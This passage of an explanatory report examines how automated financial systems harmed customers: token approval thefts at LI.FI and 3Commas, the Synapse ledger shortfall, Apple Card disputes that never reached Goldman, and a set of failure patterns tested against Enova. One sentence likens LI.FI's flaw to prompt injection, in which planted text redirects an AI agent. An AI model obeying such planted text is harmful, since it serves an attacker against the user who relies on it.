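|---|---|---|
| Exactly $100, trade completed | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly $100, trade abandoned | $100 | $100 |
| $1,000, to save time on later trades | $900 | $900 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | $5,000 |

The user with the unlimited approval may have had only $100 when granting it. The other $4,900 could have arrived later and become exposed without the user making any new decision.

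An empty wallet is not safe either, because the allowance also covers future deposits. *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction* (Sheng, Huang et al., 2026) examines six incidents of this kind, including one in 2023 at the trading service Unibot. One Unibot victim bought back the stolen token and lost it again 60 seconds later, then bought more and lost that after 84 seconds. Both times the thieves used the old approval, which stayed in place for another two hours.

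### LI.FI's missing check

LI.FI finds routes for swapping tokens and moving them between blockchains. Its main program is made of separate parts that the company can add or remove. On July 16, 2024, shortly after LI.FI added a part, thieves took tokens from 153 wallets on the Ethereum and Arbitrum blockchains, according to LI.FI's *Security Incident Report 16th July*. The average loss was about $76,000.

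Unlike every other part of LI.FI's program, the new part did not check requests against a list of permitted addresses and functions. Outsiders could therefore direct the program to withdraw tokens from people who had approved it. Each withdrawal was valid under the token's rules because an approved program had requested it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack. Prompt injection, in which planted text redirects an AI agent, exploits a similar weakness.

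LI.FI blamed "an individual human error" in overseeing the release. It listed multiple audits and an auditing firm on a monthly retainer among its safeguards, and wrote that its security policies had been "working as designed". That is hard to accept, since one person's mistake got past them. The company also already knew about this danger. The security firm PeckShield called the fault "basically the same" as one from March 2022, when 29 LI.FI users lost about $600,000, Unchained reported. LI.FI had restricted its program after that theft, but the new part lacked the same protection.

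LI.FI said the thefts began within minutes of deployment, while the security firm Decurity said LI.FI had deployed the part five days earlier, according to CoinDesk's *Defi Protocol LI.FI Struck by $11M Exploit* (2024). Both could be right if LI.FI put the part on the blockchain before connecting it to its main program on July 16.

LI.FI stopped the thefts by disabling the faulty part on every blockchain. On Ethereum, it did this 23 and a half minutes after the problem became public, according to Sheng and colleagues. This protected all its users, including those who hadn't heard the news. Users cancelled only two of the 81 active USDC approvals in the researchers' LI.FI sample over the next 30 days. Users no longer needed to cancel because of this fault, but the remaining approvals would expose them again if LI.FI made a similar mistake a third time.

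### A false reassurance about limited approvals

On the day of the theft, LI.FI said there was "no further risk to users" and that only wallets with infinite approvals had lost money. It repeated the second claim in its incident report, adding that its own tools asked for limited approvals by default.

Blockchain records contradict this. *LI.FI Bridge Hack could have been $24.5M USD!*, a post on the blog Audit Your Contracts, counted 78 victims who lost USDC on Ethereum, only 37 of whom had infinite approvals. One victim had approved $400,000 and lost a balance of $195,504. The post suggests that LI.FI wrongly assumed users with limited approvals would have already spent the money, leaving nothing to steal. Some had never used the full allowance, and others had since received more tokens.

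The post probably overstates how many victims had chosen a meaningful limit, because it counted an approval as infinite only if it equalled the largest number the system can store. In the six incidents that Sheng and colleagues studied, 269 of the 297 active approvals were practically unlimited, but 128 of those were below the maximum, which can happen when a user spends part of an unlimited approval. Still, LI.FI's statement was wrong for the victim who had approved $400,000, and it gave other people with limited approvals a reason not to check.

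The post estimated that approvals to LI.FI had exposed $24.6 million on Ethereum, about twice what the thieves took. One wallet with $2.8 million in USDC had approved LI.FI to spend up to $1 million and lost nothing.

### 3Commas denies a leak, then confirms it

3Commas customers began complaining in October 2022, according to ForkLog. Two of the victims named by Unchained reported losing $155,000 and $450,000. A third, the trader CoinMamba, said his Binance account had been exploited with a key he had created more than two years earlier and given only to 3Commas.

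The thieves did not need permission to withdraw. One Binance customer said someone had used a leaked key to buy little-traded coins and push up their price, according to cryptoeazy's *3Commas CEO confirms API key leak* (2022). People who already owned such a coin could sell at the higher price, while the customer was left holding it when the price fell. If a thief spends $10,000 of a customer's money on coins that are soon worth $2,000, the customer has lost $8,000, though the account history shows only ordinary trades.

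On December 10, 3Commas's chief executive, Yuriy Sorokin, denied that the company had leaked data. The next day he said people were circulating fake screenshots to make its security look lax and called this an "unprecedented information attack", ForkLog reported. On December 20 the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT counted 44 victims with losses of $14.8 million. The company again called the claims baseless, according to CryptoSlate's *3Commas denies accusations of leaking API data*.

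3Commas blamed phishing, in which customers had typed their keys into fake websites. This was plausible for some customers, since the company had found many imitations of its site. But on December 28 an anonymous user published a large set of keys, and Sorokin confirmed that they were real and had come from 3Commas. SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022) put the number at 100,000, while Bitdefender's *The FBI is reportedly probing 3Commas after API keys leaked on Twitter* put it at 10,000. In a later notice, 3Commas said it had learned of the hack from the public post. By the time the post appeared, customers had been reporting unauthorized trades for about two months.

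The exchanges had issued the keys, so 3Commas had to ask Binance, KuCoin and others to revoke every key connected to its service. If it had taken the complaints seriously in October, it could have asked before many of the thefts.

The total loss is uncertain. SiliconANGLE reported about $22 million, and the security firm HAPI Labs later estimated more than $27 million. Within a year of the leak, 3Commas customers again reported unauthorized trades, this time shortly after someone reset their passwords. The company said that no secret key data had leaked and that most affected accounts lacked two-factor authentication, according to Blockworks' *3Commas hit with second security breach in a year*.

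### Recovery without a bank

Banks can return unauthorized debits, and ACI had a weekend to offset the debits it made by mistake. A token transfer usually becomes final within minutes, and none of the parties handling it has promised to reverse it. To recover their money, victims depend on someone choosing to reimburse them or on the thief being caught.

LI.FI chose to reimburse every victim of the 2022 theft, most of them within 18 hours, and offered some an investment in the company instead of cash, according to Revoke.cash, a service for cancelling approvals. After the 2024 theft, which was about 19 times as large, LI.FI said it was "evaluating options to fully compensate" victims with the backing of its major investors. Revoke.cash's *2024 LI.FI Hack* mentions a voluntary compensation plan but no completed payments.

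Another company, Socket, negotiated with the thief after losing customers' tokens in January 2024. It recovered ether worth about $2.3 million and added $1.1 million of its own to repay victims in full, according to Blockworks' *Socket bridge victims will be made whole*. Full repayment was possible because the thief agreed to return most of the money and Socket could afford the rest.

Binance declined to reimburse a 3Commas user who blamed a leaked key for losses in December 2022, cryptoeazy reported. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said the loss was unverifiable and that with refunds "we will just be paying for users to lose their API keys". He had a point, because an exchange can't easily distinguish a theft from a trade the customer regrets. Banks face a similar difficulty with disputed debits, but they have rules that decide who pays while the facts are unclear.

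Stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen coins. After thieves emptied Binance's own wallets in October 2026, issuers froze about $2 billion, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*. The thieves also took ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. A freeze keeps the money from the thief without returning it to the owner, and issuers don't always act. ForkLog's *ZachXBT Criticizes Circle’s Inaction Following $16.8 Million SwapNet Hack* reported that ZachXBT criticised Circle, which issues USDC, for not acting after a theft in January 2026.

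Regulators occasionally obtain refunds, but slowly. In December 2025, Illusory Systems settled with the FTC and agreed to return money to customers affected by a $186 million hack in 2022, without admitting wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025).

### The case for broad approvals

*Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) explains that services ask for unlimited approvals so that users have fewer steps. Someone who trades every day would otherwise have to approve each trade separately and pay a network fee each time.

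Approval fees matter much less than they used to. An approval takes roughly 46,000 units of gas, the measure Ethereum uses to charge for computation. That costs about 3 cents at the prices shown in Basis Desk's *How to Revoke Crypto Token Approvals Safely* (2026), which are 0.34 billionths of an ether per unit and $1,820 per ether. Someone making 100 trades a year would save less than $3 with an unlimited approval. The saving would be about $250 at 30 billionths of an ether per unit, so unlimited approvals made more sense when the network was busier.

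Convenience is a better argument, especially for active traders and lenders. But an approval that covers, say, a month of normal trading offers much of the same convenience and keeps the possible loss near that amount.

### Unlimited approvals in 2025 and 2026

Unlimited approvals remain common. *WalletProbe* (2025) found 1,146,213 Ethereum transactions that granted one between April 2024 and April 2025. It doesn't give their share of all approvals, so it is unclear whether the practice has declined since 2022, when *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* put that share at 60 percent. Sheng and colleagues' figure of 269 out of 297 is higher, but it comes from services that thieves had attacked in 2023 and 2024. Wallet software doesn't reliably warn users. *WalletProbe* identified 26 wallet extensions that failed to flag some less common forms of approval.

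Some users now grant broader permissions through EIP-7702, a newer Ethereum feature that lets a wallet's owner give a program control of the whole wallet instead of one token. According to *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts*, over 63 percent of the transactions granting this permission were associated with attacks.

Capped and expiring permissions are also in use. USDC users can authorize, by signature, a single payment of an exact amount to a named recipient before a deadline. A study by You et al. examined 26,653 such payments on the Base blockchain, most of them made through x402, a system that lets AI agents and other software pay for online resources. The sample included only this kind of payment, so it can't show how common these payments are compared with unlimited approvals. Each payment needs a new signature, which is tedious for a person but easy for software, provided the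 user trusts the software to sign.

The trading service Matcha Meta made one-time approvals its default, and they accounted for 90 percent of its transactions. In January 2026, thieves exploited SwapNet, an outside service that Matcha Meta's users could approve directly if they switched the default off. Eighteen users who had done so lost $13.43 million, about $13.34 million of it from one user, according to Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem*. The attack began 12 blocks, or less than a minute, after that user's balance became vulnerable on Base. SwapNet took another 45 minutes to pause its program there. Users who had kept the default lost nothing, and Matcha Meta has since removed the option to turn it off.

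## Synapse and Apple Card: errors that could not be put right

Victims of the cryptocurrency thefts had no bank that could reverse the transfers. Customers of Synapse and Apple Card had regulated banks, but many still couldn't get errors corrected. Synapse Financial Technologies, whose software connected financial apps to banks, went bankrupt in April 2024. Its records showed tens of millions of dollars more in customers' accounts than its banks held. Apple Card is a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs. Tens of thousands of disputes that cardholders submitted through their phones never reached Goldman Sachs.

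### Three banks for one customer

Synapse's clients were apps that offered accounts and debit cards but were not banks. Customers dealt with the app, while Synapse passed payment instructions to partner banks and kept the ledger of each customer's balance. From 2014 it opened accounts for about 100 such companies and their users, according to Jelena McWilliams (2024). She is a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and became the trustee in charge of Synapse after it failed.

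In 2023, Synapse began moving many customers' deposits out of Evolve Bank & Trust, a partner since 2017, and spreading them among other banks. It marketed this as a way to get more deposit insurance. Apps chose whether to take part, but their customers had no control over how Synapse moved or tracked the money, according to the CFPB's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025).

One customer could now depend on three banks. A paycheck still arrived at Evolve, because the employer had the Evolve account details. Synapse then swept the money through its brokerage subsidiary to a bank such as AMG National Trust, which held it in a pooled account with other customers' deposits. When the customer paid a bill, a third bank, Lineage, sent the payment on Synapse's instructions. Debit card purchases went through Evolve.

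A bank can see the total balance of a pooled account, but it needs another record to know how much belongs to each person. Synapse was responsible for keeping that record across all the banks.

### The freeze

Synapse had a buyer when it filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024, and one condition of the sale was that the customer accounts at Evolve be fully funded. Synapse and Evolve had both known since at least September 2023 that those accounts were short by tens of millions of dollars, but they couldn't agree on who was responsible.

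On May 11, Evolve lost access to the Synapse dashboard that showed customers' balances and transactions. Synapse also stopped sending its daily ledger reports. Evolve froze all activity for these customers the same day, and Lineage froze their transactions too. Without current balances, a bank that kept processing payments could have paid one customer with another's money.

The freeze left customers unable to use their cards, withdraw savings or receive their wages. The CFPB said only that "thousands" were affected. Some couldn't buy food or pay rent, and others incurred late fees on bills they had the money to pay. David Schulzinger had put about $53,000 into Yotta, an app that offered savers cash prizes, after his wife's health emergency in 2023. He still couldn't withdraw the money in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over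 Fund* (2025).

Deposit insurance did not cover the shortfall because it pays only when a bank fails. Synapse was not a bank, and its partner banks stayed open.

### Why a bank cannot simply pay the balance on the screen

Suppose a company like Synapse keeps a ledger for three customers, Ana, Ben and Cara, who have $1,000 each. According to the ledger, Ana's and Ben's money is at North Bank and Cara's is at South Bank. South Bank holds $1,000, but North Bank holds only $1,200 because the company instructed it last month to move $800 out of its pooled account.

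| What may have happened to the $800 | Ana's money | Ben's money | Cara's money | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana spent it, and the ledger omitted the purchase | $200 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Ben spent it, and the ledger omitted the purchase | $1,000 | $200 | $1,000 | $0 |
| It went to South Bank and replaced $800 that Cara had spent, and the ledger omitted both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $0 |
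| The company paid its own bills with it | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 |

If North Bank pays Ana the $1,000 shown in her app and the first explanation is right, it will have only $200 left for Ben. South Bank can't safely pay Cara either, even though its balance matches the ledger, because under the third explanation $800 of the money it holds belongs to Ana and Ben.

To find out which explanation is right, someone has to reconcile the ledger with the banks' records, which means comparing them entry by entry and accounting for each difference. A company that reconciles daily has only one day's transactions to search when a difference appears. Until the three customers' records are reconciled, the banks can safely pay each of them $200, the least that each is owed under any of the explanations.

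The court overseeing Synapse's bankruptcy had a similar choice. *Synapse bankruptcy trustee says $85 million of customer savings is missing* describes two of the options McWilliams presented. The banks could pay in full the customers whose accounts had been reconciled and delay paying the rest, or they could spread the shortfall evenly and release some money sooner. In the example, an even split would give each customer about $733. If Ana had spent the $800, she would receive $533 too much, at Ben's and Cara's expense.

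### Synapse and Evolve blame each other

Sankaet Pathak, Synapse's co-founder and former chief executive, says technical problems and the departure of Mercury, another financial technology company, from Synapse's platform left Evolve about $92 million short (Mikula, 2025, *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout*). Finra, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, gave the same figure for a bank that appears to be Evolve in a case against two people connected with Synapse's brokerage. Finra's figure supports Pathak's number more than his explanation, because Finra was comparing the bank's money with Synapse's own ledger.

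Evolve blamed Synapse and acknowledged holding only a smaller part of the customers' money. It hired a consultant to calculate balances from its own records, the Federal Reserve's and those the trustee could provide. If Synapse's ledger omitted withdrawals, part of the shortfall may never have been real money, as in the first three rows of the table.

Evolve had reason to investigate long before the freeze. Mikula reports that in November 2022, an Evolve manager and Synapse exchanged emails about discrepancies of hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2024, Evolve's auditor asked Synapse to confirm the balances it held at the bank. Synapse's lawyer replied that Evolve's list of accounts included 113 that Synapse had not opened and omitted 29 that seemed to belong there. Emails in the court record show no reply from Evolve to the lawyer's requests to discuss this, and the auditor approved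 the bank's financial statements the next month. Todd Baker of Columbia University told Mikula that an accounting audit isn't meant to capture this kind of risk.

McWilliams could not settle the dispute. She wrote that the "exact amounts and sources of the shortfall have not been clearly established", according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. Synapse had no money for a fuller investigation, and some banks refused to share their data voluntarily, according to *Synapse Financial Trustee Seeks to End Chapter 11 Case*.

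The CFPB sued only Synapse, for failing to keep adequate records and to make sure they matched the banks'. Synapse settled, so no court has ruled on where the money went. Banking regulators have acted against two of the banks. Evolve's main federal regulator issued an order against it, and Lineage agreed to a consent order with the FDIC in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026).

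### What Synapse's customers got back

AMG began paying customers in May 2024, and Evolve and Lineage followed in June, but some people waited more than eight months. The banks eventually paid out the "vast majority" of the $219 million they had frozen, according to PYMNTS's *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion*.

Estimates of the remaining shortfall range from $46 million to $95 million. The lowest comes from early court filings, which put customers' balances at about $265 million and the banks' holdings at about $219 million. McWilliams later estimated the shortfall at $65 million to $95 million, and the CFPB, citing her work, used $60 million to $90 million. Across these estimates, dividing the $219 million among customers in proportion to their balances would have given them between 70 and 83 cents per dollar.

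In June 2025, while McWilliams was trying to end the bankruptcy case, the CFPB asked the court to keep it open. In August, the bureau sued Synapse. Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund counted this as the only new case under the bureau's new leadership. Synapse agreed to a $1 penalty. The CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc.* explains that even this amount mattered because the bureau can use its victims relief fund only for people harmed by conduct that led to a penalty.

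On November 28, 2025, the bureau allocated $46,248,291 from the fund to Synapse's customers without explaining the figure. The amount is close to the gap in the early court filings, but also to the fund's available balance. It is about 98 percent of the $47.3 million available on September 30, according to the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026). The bureau may have calculated what customers had lost, or it may have given them nearly everything in the fund. The money would cover between 51 and 77 percent of the shortfall as the bureau itself estimated it. John McNamara, a former CFPB official, called the amount "on the far light end of what consumers lost" in American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*.

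The allocated money still has to be paid out. Mikula calculated that in past cases the CFPB took an average of 682 days from the final judgment to the first payment. At that pace, Synapse's customers would receive their first payments in late July 2027, more than three years after the freeze, though Mikula thought the quick allocation suggested a shorter wait. Other payments from the fund have also been slow. In March 2026, more than three years after its order against the savings app Hello Digit, the bureau still listed that case among those in which it expected to begin payments that fiscal year.

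### How a disputed charge disappeared

Apple and Goldman introduced the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple designed the screens customers used, while Goldman lent the money and agreed to investigate disputes, such as those over charges the customer had not made or items that never arrived.

To dispute a charge, a customer selected it in the iPhone's Wallet app, tapped "Report an Issue" and chose the type of problem. The phone then opened the Messages app with a prewritten message. When the customer sent it, Apple's system was meant to connect them with Goldman.

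On June 25, 2020, Apple added a second form. Customers reporting certain types of problem received a reply with a link to it, asking for "a little more information about this transaction". If the customer didn't complete the form, Apple didn't send the dispute to Goldman. Neither company contacted the customer again or made clear that an unfinished form meant no investigation. The CFPB found that this had happened to tens of thousands of disputes by the end of July 2021.

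The customer's first message could already count as a formal notice of a billing error, because the card agreement and monthly statements told customers they could get in touch through Messages. Asking for details was reasonable, since a message that only names the type of problem tells an investigator little, but Apple could have forwarded the message immediately and collected the details afterwards. Customers who ignored the form might then have had a weaker case, but Goldman would at least have known about it.

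Goldman often mishandled the disputes that did reach it. The law gives a card issuer 30 days to acknowledge a billing error notice and at most 90 days to resolve it. According to the CFPB, from August 2019 to at least December 2021, Goldman was late in sending, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgments and 145,000 decisions. In about 124,000 disputes, it sent neither on time.

Some customers didn't know whether they had to pay a disputed charge to avoid interest. Others had a temporary credit that Goldman might take back. In tens of thousands of cases, customers reported unauthorized charges and Goldman held them liable without investigating properly. It also reported hundreds of customers' unpaid charges to credit bureaus while the disputes were still open, which affected those customers' credit records.

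Four days before the launch, Goldman's board received a presentation based on an outside assessment, which said that the disputes system was "not fully ready" but that there were "no significant impediments to launch". The launch was already more than five months behind its target date, and the contract let Apple seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. This clause gave the bank a reason not to wait, though the CFPB did not find that it made Goldman launch too soon.

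Apple and Goldman also made hard-to-undo errors with interest-free instalments. Thousands of customers complained that they were charged interest on Apple devices they thought the instalment plan covered automatically. Until at least August 2020, a customer who had missed the plan at checkout had to return the device and buy it again to join. Goldman's software also applied more than 10,000 refunds to instalment balances, though the card agreement had led customers to expect otherwise.

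### What the Apple Card orders required

In October 2024, the CFPB fined Apple $25 million and Goldman $45 million. It ordered Goldman to set aside at least $19.8 million for customers, minus any qualifying refunds it had already made. Apple had to forward disputes in future but did not have to compensate customers.

Goldman had to write to customers whose disputes it had received before September 22, 2021, and had neither credited nor reinvestigated. The letter would say that the bank might have decided wrongly and give them 120 days to ask for another review. A customer who had disputed a charge in 2019 might need to remember the details more than five years later.

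The order gave future customers stronger protection. If Goldman fails to acknowledge a billing error notice within 30 days, it must credit the full disputed amount, even if the charge was correct. The requirement applies only to Goldman, so it would not bind another bank that took over the card.

Neither company admitted the findings. Apple said it had learned of the problems years earlier and called the card "one of the most consumer-friendly credit cards available", according to ABC News' *Apple and Goldman Sachs must pay $89 million for mishandling Apple Card*. Goldman said it was proud of the card and pleased to have reached a resolution. Both said they had already helped affected customers.

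The CFPB ended Apple's order on September 22, 2025, after 11 months, and waived any failure to comply with it. Apple had already paid its penalty, according to the CFPB's *Apple Inc*. The CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* still listed no termination in July 2026. So Goldman apparently remains under an order to investigate the disputes it receives, but Apple is no longer under an order to send them. Apple could still break the law by failing to forward disputes, but the CFPB would have to bring a new case.

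### What a repair needs

To correct an error, a company needs a record of what customers asked for and what happened to their money. ACI could reverse its mistaken mortgage debits within days because it had the original files. Synapse also had a ledger, but the banks could not rely on it, and they took months to reconstruct balances from other records. If each bank had kept its own record of every customer's share and compared it daily with Synapse's, it could have continued to pay customers when the dashboard went down. Apple Card's records were good enough for the CFPB to establish that Apple had not passed on tens of thousands of disputes.

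No single company was responsible for an Apple Card complaint from beginning to end. Goldman had agreed to investigate disputes, but Apple controlled whether it received them. Customers who heard nothing couldn't tell which company had their complaint. Synapse's customers had the same problem with more companies, because the app, Synapse and several banks each handled part of the account.

Apple and Goldman could both afford to correct their errors; Goldman had $538 billion in assets. Digit could also afford the refunds it refused, so having the money doesn't guarantee a company will pay. But Synapse had nothing left to cover the shortfall, and its customers had to rely on penalties the CFPB had collected from other companies.

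Penalty money may not be available for the next group of victims. Apple and Goldman paid a total of $70 million into the CFPB's civil penalty fund in November 2024, and by the end of May 2025 the CFPB had allocated all of the fund's available money to victims in other cases. The fund took in $175.7 million in penalties in the year to September 2025, but less than $7 million of that arrived after January.

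## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Customers noticed the problem first in at least four of the eleven cases below. In another four, the public record doesn't establish who did. Detection took less than a day at ACI and more than two and a half years for Betterment's coding errors.

| Case | Authority | Immediate cause | Who noticed first | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
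| Digit | Bank debits, with amount and date left to software | Forecasts from old balances | Customers | Unknown; Digit knew the software's limits from the start, the CFPB found |
| ACI | Bank details kept from earlier mortgage payments | Test files reached the live system | Borrowers | Less than a day |
| Wealthfront | Discretion to trade | No check for wash sales | Unknown | Unknown; the false claim stood for over three years |
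| Betterment | Discretion to trade | Fewer scans, coding errors | The company; for the coding errors, a client and an outside adviser | Over two and a half years for the coding errors |
| Schwab | Discretion to invest | Cash share chosen to earn revenue | The company | Known from the start |
| App stores | Card on file | One password allowed a child's later purchases | Parents | Varied; many parents probably never noticed |
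| Payday lenders | Bank debits for loan payments | Repeated or split debits from empty accounts | Unknown | Unknown |
| LI.FI, 2024 | Token approvals | New code lacked a check | Unknown | Same day |
| 3Commas | Trading keys | Leaked keys | Customers | About two months until the company confirmed the leak |
| Synapse | Control of payment instructions and the ledger | Ledger and bank balances did not match | Synapse and Evolve | Unknown; both had seen discrepancies by November 2022 |
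| Apple Card | Card account, with disputes sent by phone | Unfinished forms kept disputes from the bank | Unknown | Unknown; the fault lasted at least 13 months |

| Case | People affected | Money at stake | Remediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 1 to 2 percent of users | Unknown | At least $68,145 ordered |
| ACI | 478,568 accounts | $2.39 billion in entries, nearly all cancelled | Most debits reversed within days; up to $6.5 million for claims |
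| Wealthfront | At least 31 percent of enrolled accounts | Unknown | None ordered |
| Betterment | At least 25,000 accounts | About $4 million in tax benefits | $9 million fund |
| Schwab | Unknown | Unknown | $187 million fund |
| App stores | Unknown; tens of thousands complained about Apple | Unknown | At least $51.5 million from Apple and Google; claims process at Amazon |
| Payday lenders | Half of the online borrowers in a CFPB study | $185 in bank fees each, on average; total unknown | $7.5 million from EZCORP; otherwise unknown |
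| LI.FI, 2024 | 153 wallets | $11.6 million | Voluntary plan; payments unconfirmed |
| 3Commas | At least 44 | $14.8 million to over $27 million | Unknown |
| Synapse | Thousands at least | $219 million frozen; $46 million to $95 million missing | Most frozen money returned; $46.2 million allocated for the rest |
| Apple Card | Tens of thousands of disputes | Unknown | At least $19.8 million from Goldman, minus earlier refunds |

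Customers' total losses are unknown in six of the eleven cases. A regulator can prove that a company made a false statement or sent a letter late without calculating how much each customer lost.

### Seven failure patterns

A failure pattern is useful only if two people would sort the same case the same way. The tests below therefore use facts that a regulator's order or an incident report normally contains, and they do not depend on what the company intended.

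| Pattern | Test | Cases that meet it | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise stronger than the software | The company told customers something specific that its software, as built, could not deliver | Digit, Wealthfront, Betterment | ACI, Schwab |
| Unmonitored situation | The company had the data to spot the harm, but neither staff nor software was checking for it | ACI, Wealthfront, Betterment | Digit, Schwab, Amazon, Synapse |
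| Unchecked or unannounced change | Harm began when the company changed working software or its rules without testing the effect on customers or telling them | Betterment, LI.FI, Apple Card | Digit, Wealthfront, Schwab |
| Authority wider or longer than the task | The permission could move more money than the task needed, or it outlasted the task | ACI, app stores, LI.FI, 3Commas | Wealthfront, Betterment, Schwab |
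| No stopping point | The software repeated an action after receiving a signal that it had failed | Payday lenders | ACI, Schwab, app stores |
| Design that favours the operator | A feature that cost customers money also brought the company revenue | Digit, Schwab, app stores, payday lenders | ACI, Wealthfront, Betterment, LI.FI |
| Slow or refused remediation | Six months after learning of the harm, the company had not repaid customers it could identify | Digit, Betterment, Schwab, Amazon, Synapse, Apple Card | LI.FI after its 2022 theft |

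Schwab's fault lay in the design, because its software could have held less cash at any time Schwab chose. It is still the hardest case to classify, because Schwab told clients that its service would seek "optimal" returns, which sounds like a promise the software couldn't keep.

The revenue test excludes features that only save the company money, because almost every missing safeguard saves money. Betterment's alternate-day scans eased the load on its trading system but brought in no revenue, so the test excludes them.

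The six-month limit for remediation is arbitrary. With a one-month limit, ACI would also count, because correcting the last borrowers' accounts took more than a month.

### A check against another lender

The tests were written to fit the eleven cases, so they need checking against a separate one, that of the online lender Enova. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Enova International, Inc* (2023) describes violations involving over 111,000 consumers, many of whom Enova debited, or tried to debit, without their consent. Enova settled without admitting the findings.

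Several of Enova's failures match the patterns closely. In 2020, Enova launched new software for handling leads, which are loan applicants' details bought from other companies. Nobody checked whether the software would overwrite existing borrowers' bank details, although the bureau had penalized Enova for the same problem the year before. The software overwrote them for the next two months, and Enova debited or tried to debit 356 people's payments from accounts they had not authorized it to use.

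Enova also let borrowers move a due date online and told them the new date was "confirmed", then debited or tried to debit 296 of them anyway. In some cases the system had already generated the original payment and could not cancel it.

Payday borrowers who extended their loans had a similar experience. Enova told them it would collect only a fee on the original due date. The day before, its system compared the loan balance with the balance at approval and cancelled the extension if they differed. So a borrower who had paid part of the loan early lost the extension and could owe the whole remaining balance the next day. Enova took or tried to take that balance from more than 2,500 people.

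One failure fits none of the seven patterns. In August 2019, a coding error made Enova debit or try to debit 156 borrowers in Idaho one to three times more than they had authorized. Enova found the error within a week and says it repaid over $35,000. Ordinary bugs that a company catches quickly may be the most common kind of failure and the least likely to appear in an enforcement record.

### Software, management or marketing

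The cases differ in which single change would have prevented the harm. Better code alone would have prevented it at LI.FI and for Betterment's disabled accounts. An accurate description of the service would have solved most of the problem at Wealthfront, whose clients typically lost little money, and would have let clients compare Schwab's service with a rival's. But an accurate description would not have helped the mortgage borrowers ACI debited, most of whom had probably never heard of the company.

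People who examined Digit drew different lessons from the case. Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, compared "faulty algorithms" with faulty advertising, as Goodman and Tilley reported. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022) concluded that companies should not overpromise and should respond to complaints. The order cited only false statements, which fits the second reading better. But honest advertising alone would not have protected customers who still signed up from overdraft fees, because only Digit's managers could decide to leave a larger margin or repay every fee.

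Management also helps explain how long a failure lasts. Enova made similar errors but took very different amounts of time to find them. It caught the Idaho error in a week. Borrowers complained about the due-date feature soon after it began, but Enova took three months to recognise a systemic problem. It took four months to recognise one with another feature, which let borrowers skip a payment. From as early as 2013 until 2019, it treated complaints about duplicate card payments as isolated. The Idaho error may have been easier to spot because it affected one state at one time, but in the slower cases customers had already told Enova what was wrong.

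### Whether human staff would have done better

Enova's own employees caused the duplicate card payments by repeating charges after a misleading error message, as a badly written program would. They took payments by phone through an outside vendor's system, which sometimes reported that a payment had failed when it had gone through. The employees then ran the card again, in some cases up to four more times, until the error message stopped. This affected 1,378 people, and Enova says it repaid them over $457,000, or about $330 each on average.

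Staff and software sometimes failed in the same feature. Some borrowers who had arranged to skip a payment still faced a debit because an employee forgot to cancel it. Others faced one because the system could not process skip requests for anyone behind on the loan.

Conventional banks make payment errors too. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022) lists misapplied loan payments, wrongful fees and wrongful vehicle repossessions.

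Broader figures come from Australia, where financial companies must report their own significant breaches of the law to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). ASIC's *Insights from the reportable situations regime* (2024) records 12,298 reports in the year to June 2024. Companies named staff negligence or error as a root cause in 60 percent of the reports and a system deficiency in 7 percent.

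Those shares probably overstate the role of staff. Felicity Healy, a lawyer quoted by Money Management, said companies overused the "staff error" label. In an earlier year's data, staff error was the only cause given in 55 percent of reports where the company had disclosed similar breaches before. If different employees keep making the same mistake, something in the training or the system is probably causing it. Counting reports also gives one clerk's mistake the same weight as a system fault that overcharges thousands of people.

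Human staff would probably have caused most of the same kinds of harm. A human adviser following Schwab's instructions would have held the same amount of cash, and a salesperson could have promised that Digit would never overdraw an account. But human staff would often have affected fewer people, since no team of clerks could have typed ACI's 1.4 million entries in an evening. However, scattered mistakes by employees are harder to trace than an error that software repeats everywhere, because the software can leave a complete record of it. Such a record let ACI reverse its debits within days.

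### Visible errors and final payments

Errors that affect many customers can take longer to find than errors that affect one. ASIC reported that companies took a median of 49 days to identify and start investigating a breach that affected one customer, but 873 days for breaches that affected 100,000 or more. This may be partly because a fault reaches more customers the longer it runs. A fault in a shared system may also look normal to everyone who uses it.

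Whether customers can recognise an error seems to matter more for detection than how many of them it affects. ACI's error reached nearly half a million accounts and came to light in less than a day because borrowers could see the debits, whereas Betterment's joint trust clients had nothing unusual to notice.

Quick detection does not help much if nobody can reverse the payment. LI.FI and ACI both learned of their failures within about a day, but ACI offset nearly all its debits before money left the accounts, while LI.FI could only prevent further thefts. Betterment's clients mostly noticed nothing, but they were better off than LI.FI's victims in one respect, because a solvent company could calculate and pay what it owed them years later.

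None of the eleven cases clearly combines a silent error with an irreversible payment. Such a failure would be the hardest to correct, because the money would be gone before anyone noticed the error.

### What enforcement records overstate

Regulators tend to pursue failures that are large, provable and badly handled. A company that finds an error in a week and repays everyone gives them little reason to act. The Idaho error became public only because the CFPB was already investigating Enova over other debits. Slow or refused remediation is the most common of the seven patterns, but regulators' choice of cases also inflates its frequency the most.

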